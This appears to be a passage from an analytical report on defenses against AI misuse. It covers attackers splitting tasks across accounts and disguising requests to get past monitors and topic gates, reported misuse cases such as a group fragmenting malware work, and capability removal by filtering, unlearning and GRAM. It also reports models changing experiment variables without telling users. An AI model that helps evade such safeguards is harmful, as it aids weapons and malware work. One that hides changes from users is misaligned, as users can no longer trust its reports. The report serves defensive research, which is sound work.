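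Several of the practical defenses relied on a judge with only 2 billion parameters that read the first 400 characters of each request, while the legitimate requests had a median length of more than 6,000. The comparison also included simplified versions of the sequential monitor and of Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor. The practical defenses' poor results therefore don't rule out much better performance with stronger judges. The two policies with exact knowledge are more convincing evidence, because they could identify the parts easily but not the users who would combine them.

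TwinGate's public version blocked nothing when the researchers chose a threshold that met both limits. Fixing how it processed long requests didn't change that. Its original tests did not match harmless requests to the parts of the attackers' tasks in this way, which probably helps explain why those results were so much better.

### Where a topic gate escapes the result

The theorem applies only when each part of the task would be acceptable if a user asked for it alone. A wide topic gate breaks this condition by refusing acceptable requests along with dangerous ones. Fable 5's launch gate, which blocked almost all biology questions, would still have caught virology questions spread over many accounts.

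The theorem doesn't apply to the gate because the gate exceeds its limit on wrongful blocks. The gate might turn away nearly every legitimate virologist, while the theorem's experiments allowed a wrongful-block rate of 1%. The company can still see such a gate as doing little harm, because virologists send a small share of its traffic. In one of the researchers' replays, requests for protected parts made up 0.061% of harmless traffic. Blocking a quarter of them stopped every attack and affected only 0.016% of harmless traffic. The researchers warn that this percentage obscures the harm to people who need those parts.

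As with DecompBench, a wide gate helps only if the parts share a recognizable subject. The 91 tasks split into small programming functions that ordinary developers also request, so a gate could catch them only by restricting programming in general.

The exact result also doesn't cover weakened answers, because it assumes that the service either releases a full answer or blocks it. But suppression doesn't necessarily work better than blocking. Suppose the full model succeeds at a part 90% of the time and the fallback model 60%. A wrongly flagged user then loses a third of the value of an answer, so the developer can flag three times as many requests for the same total harm to legitimate users. But each correct flag stops the attacker only a third as often as a block would, which cancels the gain. With the numbers above, attack success would again be 94% of what it would be without a monitor.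 Suppression works better only if weak answers hurt attackers more than they hurt legitimate users, for example because an attacker has no safe way to test the result.

### What Anthropic found on its own platform

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos models, so the cases are evidence about splitting tasks and disguising requests in general, not about Fable 5's gates. They include only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

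Some users split their work much as the experiments assume. An Iranian group used free accounts in 16 single-user organizations to develop surveillance malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the group broke the work into small pieces over later sessions. A team in Yemen developing software for guided weapons hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The team test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic's investigators eventually connected the accounts in both cases, so they can sometimes link accounts, though perhaps too late to stop the early work.

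Anthropic reviewed a month of biology-related use linked to institutions of adversarial states and counted about 35 separate research projects. It described most of them as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable dual-use potential.

The five biology cases that Anthropic describes in detail show how hard it is to judge purpose. One researcher asked Claude to keep the identities of toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. In another case, later documents about modifying the chikungunya virus emphasized loss of biological function, although the original proposal was to make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and doesn't claim that they intended harm. Even the researchers may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of employees in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program,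 believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

The classifiers worked well on the subjects they were built to restrict. A researcher planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the classifiers on stronger models limited the work to two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. After reading the conversations, Anthropic judged that these models provided mostly clerical help with analysis and planning, though this estimate of uplift did not come from a controlled test.

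Account-level monitoring was harder. One account was a reseller's relay, through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. A monitor that treated the account as one person would have combined the work of strangers. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform serving dozens of life scientists, but the operator regained access within days and was using new identities within weeks. The platform also sent biology requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them.

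### Identity checks, trusted access and their costs

The August paper suggests two ways around the limit it describes. The service can get better evidence about who is behind the requests, through identity checks, payments, reputation or limits on new accounts. It can also restrict what users can do with the answers, either by permitting a particular user to do a particular kind of work (scoped authorization) or by keeping tools and outputs in a controlled environment.

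Charging for new identities would deter some attackers more than others. In the replays that allowed five attempts per part, attackers sent an average of 3.5 to 5.4 requests per task, each from a new identity. If a convincing account cost a hypothetical $20, each task would cost about $70 to $110, which a criminal group or a state could easily pay. Learning which requests get through would cost more. The attackers in those replays saw 2,048 decisions before settling on a strategy, and a new account for each would cost about $41,000 in total. That would deter many amateurs, at least if they couldn't share what they learned.

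Trusted access could do more, because it creates the familiar users that the favorable case depends on. Approved virologists get the full model, and the gate always blocks restricted work for everyone else. An attacker then gains little from opening new accounts or trying repeatedly. Anthropic concludes that trusted user programs are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably determine intent in technical dual-use work.

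But knowing who someone is doesn't reveal what they will do. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context. The theorem's hypothetical defender, which knows who combines the answers, can stop every attack without blocking anyone else only because the theorem assumes that no legitimate user collects all the parts of a harmful task. A vaccine laboratory might need all of them. Trusted access therefore still depends on someone judging the institution and the project.

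Identity requirements could also exclude legitimate users. Independent researchers, students and small companies may have no recognized institution to vouch for them, and people in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve can't apply at all. A topic gate can limit the problem by requiring credentials only for restricted help, so most people can use the model without verification.

Monitoring affects privacy more widely, because the service has to keep requests before it knows which ones matter. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology requires some data retention, and the chikungunya platform had hidden its traffic by using a service that kept no data. Sun and colleagues warn that keeping request records indefinitely would violate privacy principles. In their tests, TwinGate worked almost as well when its memory had room for records of only 25% of the requests, but its accuracy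 fell clearly at 15%. A monitor that compares accounts may also show one user's conversation to a language model alongside those of strangers. Privacy-preserving credentials could let people prove that they are approved, or that they hold only one account, without revealing their names, but the monitor would still have to read and remember their requests.

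## Removing the capability from the model instead

Gates and monitors can only act on requests they recognize. If the developer removes the capability from the weights, the defense no longer depends on recognition. A user can rename every concept in a virology question or split the question across twenty accounts, and the model still lacks the virology knowledge. Retrying also helps much less, because that knowledge is missing on every attempt.

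Removal can still fail in two ways. The knowledge may survive in the weights, where further training could bring it back, or the model may be able to do the task with its remaining knowledge. The experiments described here test the first possibility much more thoroughly than the second. They use small models trained to lack knowledge of a subject, and none involves a topic gate or steering.

### Filtering and unlearning

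The most direct method is data filtering, in which the developer deletes restricted text from the training data. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the developer has to find almost every text that contributes to the capability, and that a model may still work out harmful information from harmless data. The filter is in effect a topic gate for training data, so it also has trouble classifying text near the edge of the topic. Training text is easier to classify than requests in one respect, because people who write virology papers, for example, aren't trying to hide their subject.

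A filtered model lacks the capability for everyone. A company that wants one version for the public and another for virologists has to train two models, and frontier models are far too expensive for that.

Unlearning takes less compute because it starts from a finished model, but Siddiqui and colleagues cite several studies in which supposedly unlearned knowledge came back. So a low score right after unlearning, such as the near-chance WMDP scores described earlier, doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

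### How GRAM works

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get the equivalent of several filtered models from one training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, and they collaborated with Anthropic. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each restricted subject its own removable group of neurons.

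Every layer of a standard language model contains a block of neurons called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as a core and places a small extra module beside it for each restricted subject. In the more realistic experiments, each module was a tenth of the core's size. The layer adds up the outputs of the parts that are switched on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

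$E_1$ is the core, which is always on. $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

During training, a label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model learn from it. On ordinary text, the core and the other shared weights learn as usual. The system sometimes also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one. On virology text, the core and the virology module predict the next word together, but the system directs most of the learning into the module. The other modules stay off and learn nothing.

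Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as temporarily frozen while the model trains on restricted text, but in the experiments those weights still learned from restricted batches with a probability of 30% in the first experiment and 50% in the second. A higher probability makes the model better at the subject when the module is on, but also leaves it with more knowledge of the subject when the module is off.

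After training, the developer deletes the virology module from the public version and keeps it in the version for approved virologists. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run yields $2^4 = 16$ configurations. Roland and colleagues' main results cover five of them: the core alone and the core with each single module. They also tested all four modules together, and the model did about as well on virology as with the virology module alone.

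### What the three experiments found

Roland and colleagues didn't ask their models questions. They measured how well each one predicted text on a subject, and compared it with an ordinary model trained on all the data. Let $L(s)$ be the ordinary model's prediction error on that subject after $s$ training steps, $\ell$ the final error of the model under test, and $\ell_0$ the ordinary model's final error. The score, which they call the compute ratio, is

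$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_0)}$$

A score of 0.6 means the model predicts the text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. Its prediction error can be fairly close to that of the fully trained ordinary model, because models improve quickly at first and slowly later.

The first experiment used 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, four of which the researchers treated as restricted. In one comparison, they kept stories about alien encounters and removed stories about deadlines. GRAM and a filtered model both scored 0.99 on the alien stories, while on the deadline stories GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65. Across all five configurations, GRAM averaged 0.95 on kept topics and filtering averaged 0.96. When the researchers raised the number of restricted topics to 20, the removed topics became slightly easier for the model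 to predict, but a clear gap remained.

In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp, a programming language that few people use, stood in for specialized code. They compared GRAM with filtering, an unlearning method called MaxEnt, and adapters trained on top of a filtered model.

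They also fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens of text about the removed subject, as an attacker might, to see how much of the capability came back.

| Method | Training compute | Separate models to run for five configurations | Knowledge recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 5 times a normal run | 5 | Limited |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | Same as a normal run | 5 | Most of it |
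| Adapters | Same as a normal run | 1, plus adapters | Limited |
| GRAM | Same as a normal run | 1, plus modules | Limited |

Unlearning looked effective until fine-tuning reversed most of it. GRAM held up about as well as filtering, but so did the adapters, which are simpler and better known. The adapters generally performed worse when the researchers switched on several at once.

GRAM had a clearer advantage when the researchers labeled only half of the training data. Filtering and the adapter method treat unlabeled text as ordinary, so those models still learned the restricted subjects and scored 0.85 on them, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialized in virology, unlabeled virology text mostly trains that module too. They haven't confirmed this explanation, but the result matters because no company will label its training data perfectly.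 It also partly answers Siddiqui and colleagues' point that the developer has to find almost all of the restricted text.

In the third experiment, the researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more data for the larger ones. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, and the gap between kept and removed subjects widened as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models learn mostly general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more subject-specific information.

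Fine-tuning also recovered less in the larger models, which Anthropic presents as a sign that the protection is harder to get around at scale. But the attacker had the same half million tokens each time, which was a smaller fraction of the training data for larger models. An attacker who collected more data for a larger model would recover more, and Roland and colleagues expect that enough data would partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model. They also trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did oddly well on virology with the module on, which they attribute to poorly chosen training settings.

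Five billion parameters is small by current standards, and nobody has shown that the pattern continues in frontier models. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Prediction error is usually a good guide to general ability, but it doesn't show whether a model can plan an experiment or debug an exploit. It is also unknown whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

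The fine-tuning test is most relevant to someone who has stolen or downloaded the weights. An ordinary user can't retrain the model but can give it specialist documents to read, and the three experiments didn't measure how much of the missing capability that would restore. With GRAM, a company could delete the restricted modules before releasing an open model, so people who download it couldn't switch them back on. A topic gate doesn't offer this protection, because someone with the weights could switch it off.

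### The limit on Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and this time it restricted AI development skills during training. In the launch post, quoted in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had taken steps to limit advances in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. Both models perform "at about the level of Opus 5.5" in areas such as optimizing code for AI chips and improving language model architectures.

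This caps progress at a fairly high level. Anthropic rated the AI research abilities of Opus 5.5, released in September, as equal to or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1, the top model until then. Customers therefore lost little or nothing they already had, but they missed an improvement whose size Anthropic didn't state.

Anthropic also wrote that the training changes did not affect related skills, including coding as an agent, hardware development and traditional machine learning research. It doesn't alter these skills while the model is running, as it had planned to do with the silent safeguard for Fable 5. It kept a visible gate for a small set of topics, such as writing code for certain unusual chips, and sends requests on those topics to Opus 5.

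The quoted passage contains no named method or test results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the accompanying system card and found no meaningful differences between its training summary and earlier ones.

The method matters because limiting a capability during training doesn't necessarily remove it. If Anthropic left out certain data or practice tasks, the model never gained the extra skill, and a split or reworded request can't reach it. If Anthropic instead trained the model to do worse on recognizable AI development work, the skill may still be there. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, such training usually suppresses a capability without erasing it. A disguised request might then get around the training much as it would get around a gate. One way to test whether the skill remains is to fine-tune the model briefly on the restricted work, as Roland and colleagues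 did, and see whether its performance jumps past that of Opus 5.5.

Breunig notes that Fable 5.2 does worse than the open model GLM-5.3 on benchmarks of AI development. If those benchmarks measure the skills that were limited, Fable 5.2 gives no uplift in them to anyone who can run GLM-5.3. But the limit also holds back very few people who want to build AI faster, because they can use GLM-5.3 instead.

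In late November, some users accused Claude of silently sabotaging their machine learning projects. Breunig found no published records or repeatable experiments to support this, and suggested instead that current models make many decisions without asking. In Breunig's own experiments, Claude changed several variables between runs without mentioning it, and GPT and GLM models had similar problems. But if a limit is in the weights, a user who gets a poor answer about chip code can't tell from the session whether the limit, an ordinary mistake or a vague instruction caused it.

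### If the parts need only general knowledge

Removing specialist knowledge from a model may not stop a split task, because the parts may need only common knowledge of the field, which the model still has. *Decomposition*, a project summary from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, makes this objection to unlearning. The summary gives no figures for this, but the reasoning applies equally to filtering and GRAM. A developer who deletes advanced virology will want to keep cell biology, statistics and laboratory safety, and a dangerous project uses all of them.

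The objection is clearly right for some tasks. Removal does no better than a topic gate on the routine office work in DecompBench, which any useful model has to be able to do.

Removal has an advantage in other tasks, where at least one part is specialized. Suppose a task has six parts, one of which belongs to the removed subject. The model succeeds at each of the other five 90% of the time, and the user can't check or retry. Without any safeguard, the user completes 53% of tasks. The table shows the completion rate after removal, depending on how well the model can still do the specialist part from general knowledge. In the last column, the user can also take that part to a free model that succeeds 60% of the time.

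| Success on the specialist part after removal | Tasks completed with this model alone | Tasks completed with a free model as well |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | 47% |
| 50% | 30% | 35% |
| 20% | 12% | 35% |

If Palisade Research is right about a task, it belongs in the first row, and removal achieves little. A task belongs in the last row if its specialist part can't be reconstructed, and removal then prevents most of the harm unless another model can supply that part. If the capability were gated instead of removed, a user who successfully disguised the specialist request would be back at 53% in every row.

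GRAM provides some indirect evidence about which row is realistic. When Roland and colleagues deleted a module, prediction error rose mostly on a small number of words specific to the subject. This suggests that removal takes away specialist detail but leaves the surrounding general knowledge largely intact. How much of the missing detail a model can work out from that general knowledge depends on its reasoning. A model with 800 million parameters is unlikely to derive missing virology from basic biology, but a frontier model might derive some of it. Siddiqui and colleagues list this kind of recombination among the open problems for controlling what models can do. Removal could therefore become less effective as models get better at reasoning, even if the gap in prediction error keeps widening.

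A direct test would ask a model the same split questions with its virology module on and then off. Roland and colleagues compared those two configurations, but they measured how well the models predicted text. Their models were probably also too small for this test. Qwen2.5-7B, which is larger than any of them, scored close to chance on Brown and colleagues' hard biology questions. The test needs a model that can answer the questions with the module on, because otherwise its failures with the module off wouldn't show that deleting the module prevented anything.

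### The price of removal

Trusted users lose the capability along with everyone else unless the developer makes a second configuration. No released model provides one for the Fable 5.2 limit, because Mythos 5.2 has the same weights, so a university group studying more efficient architectures gets the same capped skills as the public. GRAM could provide the second configuration for little more than the cost of one model. The company would still have to decide who gets it, and anyone who took over an approved account would have the full capability.

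Mistakes in removal also take longer to correct. Anthropic could narrow its biology gate by retraining a classifier, but if filtering removes too much or too little, the model needs another expensive training run. GRAM is a little more flexible because the developer can set a module's strength anywhere from zero to full. But that setting can't move a single topic from restricted to permitted, because the training labels have already determined what each module learned.

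People who need the removed subject for harmless reasons may also get worse answers than they would with a gate. With a gate, a fallback model can still answer a student's virology question competently, while a model without the subject may answer it badly. The company can at least state in its documentation what the model lacks.

Anthropic acknowledges that certain dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. The topics used to test GRAM were probably among the easier ones to separate. Lisp looks unlike most other programming languages, and the cybersecurity material came from research papers, which have their own vocabulary. Practical hacking has much more in common with ordinary debugging, so it may be harder to separate.

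The capability for AI development may be even harder to remove. Speeding up code for an AI chip largely means writing a version, running it, measuring it and trying again. If Anthropic is right that the limit left agentic coding untouched, Fable 5.2 keeps its full ability to do that in other programming work. A patient user might make up for some of the missing specialist skill with more attempts. Anthropic could prevent this only by weakening the model's general coding ability, one of the main things its customers pay for.

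A developer might try to avoid these drawbacks by leaving every module on and having a classifier switch one off when a request looks restricted. Trusted users and most harmless users would be unaffected, but any disguised request that the classifier missed would again reach the full model.
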